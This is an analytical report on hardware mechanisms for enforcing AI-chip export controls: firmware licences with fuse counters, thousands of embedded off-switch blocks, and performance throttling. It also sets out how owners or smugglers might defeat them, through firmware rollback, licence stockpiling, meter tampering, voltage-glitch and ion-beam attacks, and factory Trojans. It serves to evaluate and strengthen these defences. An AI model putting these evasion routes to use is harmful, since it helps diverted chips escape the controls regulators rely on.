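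The licence counts days of running and has no expiry date. A stolen chip could sit in storage for a year and still have an unused licence when someone plugged it in. The issuer could not tell when a missing chip would stop working without knowing how its holder was using it. But the firmware does not need a reliable way to tell the date, which makes the design easier to add to existing chips.

### Running out of fuses

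To reject used licences, the chip has to store the highest licence number it has received where its owner can't change it. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner can usually write to it. If the chip signed its record, the owner couldn't forge a new one but could still restore an old copy.

Petrie's preferred solution is eFuses, microscopic switches inside the chip that can change only once. Rollback protection already relies on an eFuse counter. Each new licence would blow at least one more fuse, so a chip with n unused fuses could record at most n licences. For the chip to run for L days, licences must last at least L/n days on average.

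Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. Over five years of continuous use, that guess covers a wide range of licence lengths:

| Unused fuses | Shortest average licence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days |
| 50 | 37 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 500 | 4 days |

With 100 fuses, each licence would need to cover about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles at 1.7 GHz. Petrie's example licence covers too few cycles, so the chip would run out of fuses in less than two years. With only 10 fuses, a thief who took a chip just after it started a new licence could use it for six months.

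Restarts make the limit tighter, because a chip that has lost its balance needs a new licence to start again, and that uses up a fuse. A chip that restarted once a week would use 100 fuses in under two years, however large its licences were. If it restarted 50 times in five years, restarts could use up to 50 fuses, and each licence would have to last about 37 days to guarantee that the other 50 were enough. After the last fuse, the chip could not accept another licence until the manufacturer found another way to keep the record, and the card would not work without one.

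Petrie discusses only the loss of the balance when the chip powers off. If a reset with the power on also cleared the meter, cloud companies would use up fuses much faster. According to a post on Nvidia's developer blog, an H100 in confidential mode, which protects a customer's data from the company running the machine, resets whenever a customer's session ends.

### A fresh request at every start-up

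For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie suggests that the chip request permission at each start-up. This is essentially the general licence cycle, with random data as the nonce. The issuer could sign the request immediately if it had already approved the chip. The chip would then run for a set number of operations before requesting permission again.

The chip no longer needs a permanent record of used licences, so the number of fuses doesn't matter and the issuer can make licences as short as it likes. An owner also can't save up licences for later start-ups, because the issuer can't sign a reply to a request the chip hasn't made yet. This works only if the random numbers don't repeat. An H100 can presumably generate good ones, since it already takes part in a cryptographic key exchange with the server's main processor.

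Petrie mentions the added complexity, but honest owners would probably worry more about restarts. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 replies before it was fully running again. If the power cut had also disabled its internet connection or the issuer's servers, the chips would have to wait until these were restored. Licences stored in memory would let the chips restart on their own, which suits owners who cannot depend on a connection. The start-up version suits an issuer who worries about theft.

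### What an owner could try

Petrie is most concerned about attacks that an attacker could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. Replacing the firmware with a version that skips the licence check would be an ideal attack of this kind, because one modified file would work on every chip of the same model. Secure boot prevents this as long as the boot code is sound and the manufacturer's signing key stays secret. Ansari likewise considers weak secure boot and mistakes in the licence-checking code realistic routes for attackers, but thinks existing techniques could in principle fix both.

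Old firmware is harder to deal with because a chip sold before the update already runs a validly signed version with no licence check. Its owner has to install the new version and raise the rollback counter, which prevents a return to the old one. Petrie would then ask for an attestation report to confirm that the counter had moved. Until the owner takes these steps, the chip can run without a licence, so a smuggler with an H100 from 2023 would simply not install the update. The update would help with a chip that is stolen after its legitimate owner has installed it.

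A signed release may also have a flaw that lets users bypass the check. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly and then instructing owners to update, but someone with a diverted chip could ignore the instruction and keep the flawed version indefinitely.

Reusing a licence would be difficult with either the fuse record or the start-up request, because the owner would have to interfere with the chip itself. The owner could also try to use one licence on several chips by copying a device ID. The ID does not have to be secret, since the owner must read it to apply for a licence, but it has to be very hard to change. If a chip had no ID, Petrie would have the firmware generate a random one and keep it in secure memory, so this defence would be about as strong as that memory.

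Stockpiling licences requires no technical skill. An owner who expected to lose approval could collect licences and leave them unused until the issuer stopped signing. To limit this, Petrie suggests that regulators demand an attestation report showing that a chip has used its earlier licences before sending more. This should work against most owners, but it limits the stockpile without eliminating it. If the issuer allows five 18-day licences in advance, a diverted chip can run for up to 90 days after the issuer cuts it off. The same allowance would keep an honest owner's chip running for up to 90 days if the issuer became unable to sign new licences.

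The meter is more exposed, because an owner might interfere with the signals it relies on so that it under-records use. Petrie says this is difficult to prevent in general. He suggests taking several readings, perhaps from different clocks, and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would then lose one licence, which is mild compared with the blown circuits in FlexHEG. A smuggler would lose a licence with each failed attempt, and nobody would replace it. But a successful attack could make one licence last for years, and Petrie does not claim that the consistency check would stop a skilled attacker.

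A correct meter is useful only if the chip checks it and then stops. Petrie proposes tying the check to operations that happen often and are hard to avoid. He says only that the defences of the stopping mechanism depend on how the manufacturer builds it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure boot already prevents a chip from starting with bad firmware, so chips have one established way of stopping. They also call for more research on how users might get round such limits on current chips. A regulator's key could also be stolen, and Petrie's main remedy is to require several signatures.

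### With the chip on a laboratory bench

Petrie accepts that his design is open to physical attack unless manufacturers also change the hardware, since a firmware update cannot add a sealed enclosure. However, he thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and could be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. He rates the importance of tamper protection as medium and suggests unannounced inspections to look for tampering, though these would not cover smuggled chips.

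Ansari is less confident that attacks would be expensive. He says that commercially available tools are enough for some attacks of two kinds. One kind recovers secret keys by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and the other briefly disturbs its voltage to corrupt the licence check or the meter. He doubts that either kind would scale, as he does with attacks on an enclosure.

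The two kinds of attack would differ in usefulness against Petrie's design. Checking a licence requires only the issuer's public key, so the chip holds no secret that would let an owner forge one. An owner who stole the chip's own private key could fake attestation reports and perhaps collect more licences than they should, but only while the issuer was still willing to renew them. Once the chip had lost its approval, the owner would gain nothing from a fake report and would instead want to make the chip accept a bad licence or ignore an empty meter.

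Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers in 2025 found major weaknesses, exploitable by an attacker with physical access, in trusted hardware that much of the industry relies on. Intel (2025) responded that it still does not promise to protect against such attacks. The research concerned secrets in a server's memory, so it is only indirect evidence about licence checks. It does suggest that a manufacturer's description of hardware as "trusted" means little until one knows which attacks the manufacturer has excluded.

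Nvidia's own description of the H100's security, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), also lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, although the chip should resist basic ones. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) keeps the same exclusion for the newer Blackwell generation. The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a curious technician, but a smuggler could hire a laboratory to carry out such an attack.

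### What Nvidia has published about the H100

Nvidia has been adding firmware protections for several generations of chips. Its V100 checked that firmware was authentic. Later chips added encrypted firmware, the ability to revoke old versions, and countermeasures against attacks that deliberately cause faults, though the blog post that lists these countermeasures does not explain how they work.

On the H100 NVL, a separate controller called the CEC checks the firmware stored on the card before letting the chip start. Nvidia's product brief also lists rollback protection, key revocation, secure updates and remote attestation. Petrie reasons that rollback protection must involve secure memory, because the chip has to store the minimum firmware version somewhere. He concludes that the H100 has all the features he rates as highly important. His reading seems fair, but it shows only that some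 secure memory exists, and a licence scheme also depends on how much of that memory is free.

The device ID looks like less of a problem. Nertney says that Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture. The chip uses this key to certify a second key, which signs its attestation reports. Nvidia runs an online service that checks the reports. Isolated data centres can check them locally, though their list of revoked certificates may be out of date. Much of what is needed to identify a chip and confirm its firmware version therefore already exists.

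Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), at IBM Research and Ohio State University, give the most detailed independent account of the Nvidia H100's security system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Nvidia has left many technical details undefined, so they had to reconstruct parts of the system from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. They found, for example, that an Nvidia talk and the company's patents name different internal processors as the one that produces attestation reports.

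They found that some of the H100's firmware comes with the driver, the software through which the server controls the chip, rather than being stored on the card. The chip verifies this firmware's signature each time it loads. Nvidia could conveniently deliver a licence check this way, since most owners install new drivers anyway. But an owner could also install an old driver containing older signed firmware. The product brief describes rollback protection for the firmware stored on the card, but does not say whether it covers the firmware that comes with the driver.

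Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for users of Secure AI, Nvidia's name for its confidential computing features, rollback from version 1.8.0 or later of the HGX Hopper server firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This may mean that the hardware refuses the older version, as a licence scheme would require, or only that Nvidia won't help if something goes wrong.

Gu and colleagues also tested how much of the H100 remains visible to whoever runs the server. They checked about 4.2 million positions in the chip's control registers, the small memory cells that hold its settings. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned a value. The researchers could not tell what most of these were for and asked Nvidia to explain why they needed to stay readable. There is no evidence that any of them would help defeat a licence, but neither a regulator nor any other outsider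 could rule that out without Nvidia's cooperation.

Confidential mode is also optional. The server's operator can switch it off, and Nertney describes the blocking of the chip's debugging port as something that happens while the mode is on. If turning it off reopened the port, a licence check could not count on that protection. A designer would need answers from Nvidia to at least these questions:

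- How many fuses are unused?
- Do attestation reports include the rollback counter, or only the firmware version now running?
- Does the counter apply to firmware that comes with the driver?
- Can the firmware count clock cycles in a way that the owner cannot influence?
- How much access does the debugging port give when confidential mode is off?

The second question matters because a chip could accurately report that it was running the new firmware, then go back to the old version the next day unless its counter had been raised. Petrie hoped that manufacturers could add the counter to the report if it was missing.

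### Getting owners to install it

New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware loaded and the counter already raised. For chips in use, Petrie suggests legislation that would compel owners to update. If legislation is not possible, the US government could favour owners who had updated when they next applied to buy controlled chips, or the manufacturer could make the update a condition of the warranty. These incentives should work on a large cloud company that buys chips every year, but would have little effect on an owner who planned to sell the chips to a smuggler and close the business.

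Petrie also wants outside researchers to attack the system before anyone relies on it, because manufacturers might care more about low costs and satisfied customers than about security. He proposes that manufacturers pay rewards for reported flaws, if the law allowed it. Alternatively, the government could relax export controls on chips in which nobody had found a serious flaw. This would give manufacturers a reason to build good security, but also a reason to keep quiet about flaws they found themselves.

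Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take 3 months and a more robust version would take 6 months, with deployment possible within 12 months in the best case. He thought the task was probably simpler than building the cryptocurrency-mining limits that Nvidia introduced in 2021, since the chip would not have to detect how it was being used. He warned that the time was hard to estimate without chip details that manufacturers do not publish.

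Counted from 2024, even the longest of these periods ended in 2025. That year, O'Gara and colleagues still described research on hardware-based AI licensing as "nascent". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) again proposed that governments could introduce licensing and remote attestation through firmware updates, without physically redesigning the chips. The proposal aimed only to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. No AI chip on sale is yet known to enforce export rules through renewable licences.

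Petrie's estimates assumed that a manufacturer would start work, so the missed dates do not show that he misjudged the engineering. Outsiders cannot easily do the work themselves. They could simulate the licence check or build it on another processor, but an H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. This restriction would stop an owner from removing the licence check, but it also stops independent researchers from installing one to test it.

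## Thousands of off-switches inside one chip

The firmware design checks a chip's licence in one place, so anyone who can reliably bypass that check gains full use of the chip. In September 2025, Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposed spreading the check across thousands of small "security blocks" scattered among an AI chip's ordinary circuits. Each block checks its own licences and controls a piece of logic the chip needs to work. The blocks are part of the silicon, so nobody could add them to an existing H100.

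### One block, from power-on to zero

Each block stores a number, its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. While the allowance is zero, the logic that the block controls does not work. The block then goes through these steps:

1. It generates a random 128-bit nonce. A controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
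2. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce, and the controller passes it back to the block.
3. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation that the block lets through lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the logic halts until another licence arrives.

The controller needs little protection. A corrupt one could lose messages, but it could not make a block accept a false licence.

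Petrie's simplest example of essential logic is a switch that directs data around the chip. It reads the first bit of an address and sends the data left for a 0 or right for a 1. Other blocks might add numbers. He would put these blocks where signals have time to spare, so that the extra circuitry does not slow down the rest of the chip.

Resetting every block's allowance to zero at each restart suits export control well. A thief who unplugs a server wipes every allowance in it, and any leftover licences are useless because the blocks will generate new nonces. The thief could try to avoid this by keeping the server running on batteries during the move. Under the firmware design, by contrast, the thief could use up any licences still in the chip's memory. The drawback of the reset is that an honest owner would also need a new licence for every block after every restart.

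As in the firmware design, checking a licence takes only the issuer's public key, so the blocks store no secrets and cannot sign their own requests. The issuer receives a list of random numbers and cannot tell from them whether a request comes from an approved data centre or a diverted chip. Petrie leaves the approval decision out of the paper's scope. The issuer could ask for the chip's attestation key to sign the whole list, but that key is stored in one place, and an owner who extracted it from an approved chip could use it to request licences for a diverted one. If the issuer allowed each approved chip only one chip's worth of licences, a smuggler would need an approved chip, perhaps an old or broken one, for every diverted chip.

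### Half a percent of the chip

Nearly all of a block's circuitry is for checking signatures. Petrie cites a compact circuit of about 9,000 logic gates for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator needs only about 70 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

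10,000 × 40,000 / (80 × 10⁹) = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors "tight" for a block that also has to resist laboratory attacks. Designers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such resistance takes up area, power and design effort. This objection only partly applies to the main design, because much of a smartcard's protection hides a secret key, and these blocks don't hold one. Circuits that detect voltage tampering would still take up space. But even if each block grew to four times its planned size, 10,000 of them would take up 2% of the chip, and a designer could also use fewer.

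The random numbers, or nonces, must be long enough that a new one never matches one from an old licence, because a match would let the owner reuse that licence. In a footnote, Petrie estimates the number of old licences by assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years. The printed result is 36 × 10¹², but these factors multiply to 3.65 × 10¹². The printed figure would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about 10⁻²⁶, not the paper's 10⁻²⁵. The chance that any two of the 3.65 × 10¹² nonces match is also small, at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

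All this assumes that the numbers are truly random. The generators take their randomness from small electrical variations, and an attacker who controls the chip's power supply and temperature might be able to make the numbers more predictable. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block. That helps most if the same interference doesn't affect them all.

### What an attacker would have to repeat

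Petrie argues that locking a chip can reverse an attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one gap in a system, because one working block can spoil the computation even after the attacker has defeated the blocks around it. The attacker also has to leave the ordinary logic around each block intact, and then repeat the work on the next chip.

The system's main opponent is a secret project with about $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise. The goal is to stop the project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, so unlocking a dozen would not defeat the system. At 10,000 blocks per chip, 10,000 chips contain 100 million blocks, and the project can spend an average of $10 on each block.

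An attacker could defeat a block by rewiring it with a focused ion beam, which cuts and adds connections inside a chip. Petrie notes that the most common type, which uses gallium, is too coarse for the smallest features of current AI chips. To make rewiring harder, he would place the security transistors right beside the logic they control and give each block several copies of its allowance counter, so that one cut would not be enough. Even at an optimistic one edit a minute, a single machine would take about 190 years to make 100 million edits. Each edit could also damage the surrounding logic. If the chance of avoiding damage were 99.9% per edit, about one chip in 22,000 would survive 10,000 edits.

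These figures assume that the attacker must defeat every block, as the paper says in its introduction, but it later says that the attacker would need to disable "the majority" of them. The number depends on the wiring. If every calculation passes through several blocks, one remaining block can stop it. If each block controls only its own small part of the chip, an attacker who defeats a third of the blocks might be able to use a third of the chip, which could be worth having. Petrie asks auditors to check that several blocks control every path, which suggests the first, stronger arrangement. A chip wired that way would also tolerate fewer accidental faults.

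Brief voltage disturbances are a harder test of the argument, because one pulse through the power supply reaches all the blocks at once. Petrie replies that such attacks are unreliable and would have to succeed on thousands of separate circuits. But they might not have to succeed on all of them at the same time. Suppose each pulse has a 1% chance of making any given block add to its allowance, and a block that has done so keeps running. After about 920 pulses, only one block in 10,000 would not yet have added to its allowance.

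Petrie proposes detectors that would reset a block's allowance to zero when they sense a disturbance, so a failed pulse would undo the earlier successes. He would also have the blocks make their checks at random times, so that no single pulse could hit them all. Both defences seem sound in principle, but nobody has published a measurement of how often a pulse would get past them.

Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary. Petrie allows for a boundary, listing secure enclosures among the extra protections for a chip with these blocks.

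### Flaws that all the blocks would share

The scaling argument depends on each block being a separate obstacle. That is reasonable if an attacker has to cut each one open, but 10,000 copies of the same circuit have the same mistakes. Engineers call it common-mode failure when one cause defeats all the backups together.

The simplest case would be a design error, such as a signature check that accepted a licence made up entirely of zeros. An attacker would send that licence to every block on every chip, so the number of blocks would make no difference. The manufacturer could not repair the circuit with a firmware update. Petrie suggests using several different designs and producing several physical layouts from the main one. A new layout would hinder an attacker who had worked out where to cut, but it would still carry out the same logic, including any error.

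Someone who broke the signature scheme could likewise write licences for all the blocks. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break ECDSA, and a thief who stole the issuer's private key could write licences without breaking it. Theft would be especially damaging under this design because Petrie would build the public key into the circuit permanently. Nobody could change it after manufacture, by accident or on purpose, so the manufacturer could not replace it if the private key were stolen or lost. Petrie also recommends a different key for each batch of chips, but the factory would then have to change at least one of the masks it uses to print the circuits, which is much less convenient than loading a new key into ordinary memory.

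The attacker could also look for a path that no block controls. If the designers had left some of the multiplication circuits unguarded, a programmer could rewrite the workload to use only those, without touching the hardware. The rewritten program would run on every chip of the same model. Petrie proposes auditing the layout. This looks like one of the more manageable problems, because a computer can search the chip's connections for routes that avoid all the blocks. But the auditor would need the complete design of the chip, which companies like Nvidia keep secret.

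Deliberate changes are harder to find than omissions. A hardware Trojan is a small malicious alteration to a circuit that may do nothing until a rare event triggers it. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) inserted harmless Trojan-like patterns into rarely active parts of large chip designs, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The test did not cover every way of auditing a design, but it suggests that a clean automated scan would prove little about a chip with billions of transistors.

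### A compromised factory

Even a perfect design could be altered at the factory, which usually belongs to another company. If an employee there changed the design file for a security block, every copy of the block would contain the change. Redundancy protects against this only if the chip has several kinds of block and the employee misses one. The employee could also sabotage honest owners by adding a hidden way to make the blocks fail.

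Petrie would have inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips and compare images of them with the design. If the change is in the master file, any chip in the sample will contain it. If it affects only one chip in 100, inspectors would need to destroy 299 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one affected chip. They would then have to recognise the change in the images.

The best evidence on this last step comes from much simpler chips. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their design files to look for swapped standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28, and every swap the researchers missed was on the 28-nanometre chip. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations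 in microchips*, one of the researchers hoped that machine learning would eventually catch those swaps too.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found all the swaps in the same images by averaging many copies of each cell to remove noise and then comparing the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers. But they also found more dangerous swaps that the earlier test had not included. In all four generations, some pairs of cells with different functions looked the same or nearly the same. Often the two cells gave opposite outputs, such as a fixed 0 and a fixed 1. Such pairs were most common on the 28-nanometre chip.

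Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to design a back door for a small open-source processor. The back door would give a program privileges it should not have, and an inspector could not see it in images like theirs. In a security block, a swapped constant might leave a factory test mode permanently switched on.

The result is discouraging for sample inspections, and current AI chips have features far smaller than 28 nanometres. As a partial solution, designers can identify the confusable pairs in advance and avoid them. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to add very little area and slow the chip very little. The security blocks would be a good place to start because they occupy so little of the chip.

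However, the researchers considered only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another. A factory could also alter the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which ordinary images might not reveal. Dorschel and colleagues think no practical defence exists against a factory with unlimited freedom to cheat. They did not test whether electrical measurements would expose the swaps. Better microscopes might also distinguish some pairs of cells that looked identical in these images.

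### Blocks that fail in different ways

Petrie's main answer to shared flaws is to put several kinds of block on the same chip. If a quantum computer broke ECDSA, blocks that didn't rely on it would still need genuine licences. This works only if each kind controls enough of the chip to stop it on its own. Besides blocks that use other public-key schemes, he sketches three alternatives to the main block.

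| Kind of block | What it does without | What an attacker could target |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Random numbers | The voltage source that advances the counter |
| Shared key | Public-key signatures | Secret keys on the chip and in the issuer's records |
| Stored secret bits | Any cryptography | Bits that earlier licences have revealed |

The counter block makes its nonce from a permanent ID and a count of the licences it has used. It blows one antifuse per licence, and 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years, so the design avoids the fuse shortage that limits the firmware version. But blowing an antifuse takes a high voltage, and several blocks might share one voltage source. Petrie notes that if an attacker disabled this source, the count would stop advancing and the same licence might work repeatedly.

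The shared-key block uses AES, an encryption method in which both sides hold the same key. Each block has its own secret key, so extracting one does not unlock the others. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the issuer would have to guard ten billion keys. Ansari's warning about the cost of hiding secrets applies fully here. The paper gives the area of a protected AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on an older 40-nanometre process. This is probably a misprint, since only a few dozen logic gates would fit in that space.

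Petrie does not mention that both kinds of block would stop a licence for an approved chip from working on a diverted one, because each block has its own ID or key. The main design lacks this protection because it sends anonymous nonces, but adding some of these blocks to a chip would provide it.

The block without cryptography contains 10,000 secret bits, and the issuer has a copy. A nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence must give the bits stored there. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had kept every licence would know about half the bits needed for a typical new nonce and have to guess the other 25. That leaves 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, combinations. At one guess a second, trying them all would take 388 days, which agrees with Petrie's estimate of about a year.

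The estimate holds only if the nonce stays the same while the attacker guesses. If the block issues a new nonce after each wrong guess, the attacker already knows the bit in half the positions and can expect to guess half of the rest correctly. Each guess then has a (3/4)⁵⁰ chance of producing a correct licence, or about one in 1.8 million, and the average time to find one falls to around 20 days.

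The attack would be easier if the attacker could request new nonces freely, perhaps by restarting the chip, until an easy one came up, and then guess at it repeatedly. About one nonce in 6,500 leaves 12 bits or fewer unknown. At one nonce or guess per second, finding such a nonce would take about two hours on average, and trying every combination would take at most another 70 minutes. The attacker could work on all the blocks in parallel. The version in the paper is weaker than it looks, but a designer could repair it by making the secret and each answer four times as long.

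More kinds of block also mean more ways for an honest owner's chip to fail, because a fault in any essential block can stop the computation. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failure. Petrie expects the usual methods for testing chip components to keep this risk down. Manufacturers could also let a chip work around a few dead blocks, but an attacker could exploit that tolerance.

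### A billion dollars or a state

Petrie sets out two threat models and claims much more for the design against one than the other. The primary threat is a secret project with $1 billion, which the design is meant to resist. The project can buy good laboratory equipment, but it has to work on finished chips, so it has to do all the work of repeating each physical attack. The claim that the design can resist such a project would be plausible if the blocks had no serious shared flaw.

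Petrie calls protection against a nation state the "ambitious" model. A state might attack openly, know of secret weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, and have people inside the companies that design and make the chips. It could therefore look for the shared flaws that redundancy does not fix. Petrie offers countermeasures against such an opponent but does not argue that they would be enough.

The distinction matters for smuggled chips. A Chinese company that buys them quietly and works alone resembles the $1 billion project, but one with help from a state laboratory falls into the category for which protection is only a goal.

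### From paper to silicon

Nobody appears to have manufactured a chip with these blocks, and no independent team appears to have published an attack on the design. The case for it rests on Petrie's analysis and on published results for separate components. Ansari rates embedded off-switches as requiring research and development, the same rating he gives a co-processor that has to resist a state. Among ways of controlling what a chip does, he favours adapting existing counters for cooperative domestic companies and using sealed enclosures for international agreements. Neither recommendation includes Petrie's distributed blocks.

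The nearest published test is in a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), which added a kill switch to the circuit code of two GPU designs. In tests, the switch recognised genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and turned computing off and on. It would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area and take about 1,376 clock cycles to check a command, which supports the view that cryptographic control can fit inside a GPU with little overhead. But Forzani's design has a single switch that relies on a stored secret key, and it disables computing only when it receives an "off" command, which the holder of a smuggled chip could block. The thesis does not test whether thousands of switches would work together or survive a physical attack.

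The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has claimed more broadly that it "prototyped these capabilities itself". Its president, Anthony Aguirre, made the claim in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), referring to hardware security like that in an iPhone. The statement gives no technical details or outside test results. The institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a prototype that uses chips' existing security features to protect an AI model on someone else's machine. Neither page describes distributed blocks. Petrie now works at the institute, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *James Petrie* lists hardware-level off-switches among his current projects, so a more relevant prototype may follow.

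Even a successful prototype would take years to affect the world's stock of chips. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip contained the blocks from some date onwards, chips without them would still provide half the total after 10 months and about 6% after 40. Designing and manufacturing the new chips would take additional time before that date. The older chips would also keep working, which would make them more attractive to smugglers.

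The messages between chip and issuer may be a problem sooner. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes, presumably for each chip and each renewal. At 16 bytes per nonce, that covers only 625 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes, and a data centre with 10,000 such chips would send 1.6 gigabytes. Operators of isolated data centres may refuse to let this data out. Nonces are supposed to look random, as encrypted data does, so operators could not easily tell whether a chip was also sending out their secrets. A stolen encryption key would fit into two nonces.

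The issuer would also have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day as in the footnote. One signature could perhaps cover a whole chip's list of nonces, but each small block would then need a way to find its own nonce in the list and check it. Less frequent renewals would also reduce the load. Petrie already suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or carry the messages on a storage device.

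None of this can go ahead without a company that designs AI chips. Its engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks into an already crowded layout, and outsiders would need detailed access to the design, the factory and the way keys are handled before they could trust the result. Nvidia has shown no interest in helping. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects that kill switches create single points of failure. Petrie's design removes the single point of failure from the chip, but the issuer's key is still one.

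## Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it

Petrie's off-switches halt a chip that has no licence. A 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a slightly milder penalty. As Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal computing performance. An H100 could still do about 20 trillion operations a second at peak, enough to run tests and small programs.

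O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, divide the RAND scheme into licences, meters and "throttling actions". A throttling action is whatever the chip does when it has no valid licence. It could reduce or completely remove one capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them. A full stop is the most severe option. Al Ramiah and colleagues allow for either "automatic shutdowns or severe slowdowns" once a chip has used up its allowance. Nvidia has already sold products that slow down instead of stopping, including graphics cards that limited cryptocurrency mining and virtual GPUs that lose speed without a licence.

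### What a slow chip can still do

The clearest advantage of a fallback is that it allows an orderly shutdown. During training, the chips' memory holds the current state of the AI model, and the operator saves a copy periodically. If the chips stop suddenly, all the work since the last copy is lost, whereas slowed chips can still save it. Even if the fallback also slowed the connection to the server to 1% of its normal speed, copying out the 80 gigabytes in an H100's memory would take a minute or two.

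A slow chip is also easier to diagnose than a halted one, because the owner can run test programs on it and rule out a hardware fault. This matters less in Petrie's firmware design, where a halted chip still displays an error and can accept a new licence without running its computing cores.

Slowing chips down should also reduce the harm from mistakes, but a fallback to 1% of normal speed reduces it very little. Suppose a fault at the issuer leaves 10,000 honest chips without licences for a day. The owners would lose 10,000 chip-days of work under a full stop and 9,900 under RAND's fallback. A fallback to 50% would halve the loss, but it would also let every smuggled chip run at half speed.

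In a large training run, a slow chip can do more harm than a failed one. Because the chips wait for each other's results, one chip running at 1% of its normal speed could make each step take up to a hundred times as long. Operators usually notice a failed chip quickly and replace it, but they may have to search for a slow one. A licence scheme for large clusters would need to warn the operator well before the slowdown began.

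### A simulated A100

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and Wentzlaff, July 2026) appears to be the most detailed study of how to slow down an AI chip. The Princeton group tested ten possible controls in a cycle-by-cycle simulation of the A100, the Nvidia data centre chip that preceded the H100. The simulated chip ran the main calculations of three language models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B). The group cut each resource in steps to one eighth of its normal level, or raised each delay to eight times normal, and measured how much longer the calculations took.

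A language model answers a question in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prefill does many calculations with each piece of data it fetches, so the chip can usually keep calculating while it waits for more. Decode does few calculations per piece of data, so the chip spends much of its time waiting.

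Two of the most effective controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by all the chip's cores. It keeps copies of recently used data so that the cores don't have to fetch them from the slower main memory. On the simulated chip, each piece of data can go in any of 16 slots, called ways. One control blocks some of these ways, and blocking 14 leaves an eighth of the cache usable. The other makes each request to the cache take longer.

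| Control at its deepest setting | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cache ways cut to 1/8 | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay raised eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| Cache response rate cut to 1/8 | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory ports cut to 1/8 | 63% | 17% |
| Clock of the on-chip network cut to 1/8 | 87% | 59% |
| Main-memory clock cut to 1/8 | 60% | 68% |

In the first two results, a small cache mainly slows prefill and a slow cache mainly slows decode. Prefill uses the same data repeatedly, so with a small cache the chip has to keep fetching it from main memory. Decode reuses little data, so cache size has little effect on it. When the cache is slow, the chip can do other calculations while it waits for data during prefill, but not during decode.

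Ma and Forzani recommend the first four controls in the table. They reject the clocks, which were effective but slow down too many kinds of work at once. They also reject another way of shrinking the cache, reducing the number of sets it is divided into, because performance did not fall steadily as sets were removed.

### Work that escapes the slowdown

If an expired licence triggered only one of these controls, some kinds of work would barely slow down. A diverted chip with most of its cache ways blocked would still decode at 97% of its normal speed. Some AI companies already run prefill and decode on separate chips, so a buyer could use the diverted chips for decode and rent others for prefill.

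The buyer of a chip with a slowed cache could also try to recover some speed by handling more requests at once, if the chip had enough memory for them. Ma and Forzani varied one dimension of the main matrix multiplication from 128 to 4,096. In decode, this dimension is the number of requests the chip handles together. The longer cache delay was effective when the dimension was small and the other three controls when it was large, with the crossover somewhere between 512 and 1,024.

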